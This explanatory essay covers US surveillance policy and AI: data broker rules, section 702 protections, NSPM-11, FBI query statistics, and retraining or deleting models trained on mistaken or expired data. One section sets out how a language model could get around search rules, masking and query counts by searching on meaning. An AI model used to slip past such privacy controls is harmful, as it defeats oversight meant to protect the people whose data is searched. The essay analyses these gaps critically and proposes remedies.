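There is no minimum for data that a seller markets as being about government staff, or for location data from listed sensitive sites. Brokers may not sell data outright to the six countries, but companies may still make contracts with suppliers, employees and some investors if they meet security requirements. An American broker who sells to a buyer in any other foreign country must get the buyer to promise not to pass the data on to the six.

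The rule applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. This is sensible, because location data can identify a phone's owner if it shows the phone at one address every night and at an air base every day. But the rule can't recover data that foreign governments already have, and a buyer in a third country may break its promise without the broker finding out.

It also exempts the US government's own official business. An American broker cannot sell a Chinese company location data on 1,001 phones because the sale is considered too dangerous, but an American agency can buy such data on 100 million. Unlike the Chinese company, the agency answers to Congress and American courts. Still, the Justice Department has accepted that these records reveal a great deal about people even without their names, which undermines any claim that buying them is a trivial intrusion.

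### What AI changes

Before language models, analysts usually linked two collections of data by finding something they shared, such as a phone number. A model can also compare the content and style of what people wrote. Just Security cites studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified people in anonymised interviews. With a model, one analyst could search millions of records by asking a single question, such as who is likely to organise a protest.

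Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that this weakens three protections for Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with a foreigner's:

- **Retention.** The agencies generally have to delete such messages after five years unless a senior official finds in writing that they have intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of these findings for an official to sign.
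- **Masking.** Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst must ask for the name. A model that reads several reports together may work out who it is without a request.
- **Search rules.** The restrictions apply when someone types an American's name, number or address. A model that searches by meaning can find the same person without it.

There is no public evidence that an agency has used a model in these ways. Any view the court has of AI under section 702 is secret, and the studies used public or research data. The first danger depends on an official signing without reading, which can happen without AI. The third danger is the most convincing because it follows from how the rule works. An agency could address it by counting every search that returns an American's messages, whatever the analyst typed.

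A model can also be wrong about people. Suppose an agency runs one on a million Americans, ten of whom are planning an attack, and the model judges 99% of people correctly. It will probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people (1% of 999,990), so roughly one flag in a thousand will be right. Just Security points out that nobody can properly measure that accuracy. If a flagged person never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind.

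### The privacy clause of NSPM-11

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises responsible use of AI. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and the laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, but the memorandum gives no procedure for it. The final section states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

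*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, compares the memorandum with the Biden-era framework it replaced, which banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum practices. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's use of the word "citizens", since US privacy protections extend to many noncitizens.

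The second objection is probably less serious, because a presidential memorandum can't amend the Privacy Act or the surveillance act, both of which protect permanent residents. The wording could still matter where agencies write their own rules, as they do for data they buy. The comparison with the old framework is the stronger point, although Just Security, which preferred that framework, concedes that it left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight. A clause that forbids unlawful surveillance adds little when the law already lets agencies buy records of a million people's movements. The governance policy due in September 2026 could supply the missing detail, if it was completed and is available outside the agencies.

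### Do existing laws suffice?

The Pentagon's technology chief has said that the department needs no further restriction on AI because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. How reassuring that is depends on the definition of mass domestic surveillance, which the government does not apply to purchased data or to foreign intelligence programmes that incidentally collect Americans' messages.

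The FBI's record under section 702 partly supports both sides. The surveillance court found that the bureau's violations of the search rules were "persistent and widespread". Staff had searched for people arrested at protests and, in one batch, for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The rules were already in force at the time, so the law alone did not prevent these searches.

The FBI's searches for Americans then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. The count rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, though ODNI described it as having "slightly increased". Detailed rules, a court and published counts seem to have restrained the FBI. But the counts cover only searches that use an American's identifier, so they could stay low even if analysts found the same people through an AI assistant. No comparable court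 oversees bought data or collection under Executive Order 12333.

Officials also say they can't do without the data. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director told Congress that delay in restoring section 702 would endanger lives. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 data. That figure comes from the agencies that want the power renewed, and it measures how much they use the data rather than what they would lose under stricter rules.

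The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members have clearance to see secret programmes, concluded in 2023 that section 702 was valuable. A majority of its members also found little evidence that the FBI's nearly 5 million searches for Americans between 2019 and 2022 had been of much value, and recommended that the surveillance court approve such searches. The need for the foreign data is therefore well supported, but that need is a weak argument against requiring a judge's approval to search the data for an American. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum to start new investigations.

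A panel that ODNI (2022) commissioned agreed with officials that bought data has clear intelligence value, but warned that it could also help someone blackmail, stalk or harass people. The panel reached that view before agencies had language models to search the data.

### Correcting a record after training

Suppose the accountant never rang the smuggler, and a clerk had mistyped a digit. Two years later, the intelligence service finds the mistake. Someone can correct the original entry in a minute, but the service also has to find

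- the copy in its assistant's document store,
- summaries that repeated the error, some of which analysts have since filed as reports,
- any training collection that included the entry or the summaries, and
- every model trained on those collections.

A good provenance record makes the search much easier, but the service cannot edit a model like a database entry. It has to retrain each model from scratch or rely on unlearning, which is hard to verify.

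The mistake can hurt other people too. A model that scores travellers for risk may have learned from her file to rate charity accountants who phone a certain region as suspicious. Deleting her name from its answers would not stop it from rating other accountants the same way, even if they were never in the data.

Civilian regulators have begun to require the deletion of AI models built from unlawfully used personal data, as well as the data itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that they could order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model, but neither they nor the FTC can order an intelligence agency to do so.

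Retention limits have the same problem. Suppose an agency collects a message in January 2027 and must delete it in January 2032. If it trains a model on the message in December 2031 and uses the model for three years, the message can influence decisions until the end of 2034. An agency could avoid this by retiring each model when the oldest data it was trained on must be deleted, or by keeping personal records in a searchable database and not training on them. In an intelligence bill, members of the U.S. Congress proposed requiring agencies to purge purchased data about Americans that they had acquired incidentally. If agencies apply such a rule only to their databases, models already trained on the data will stay in use.
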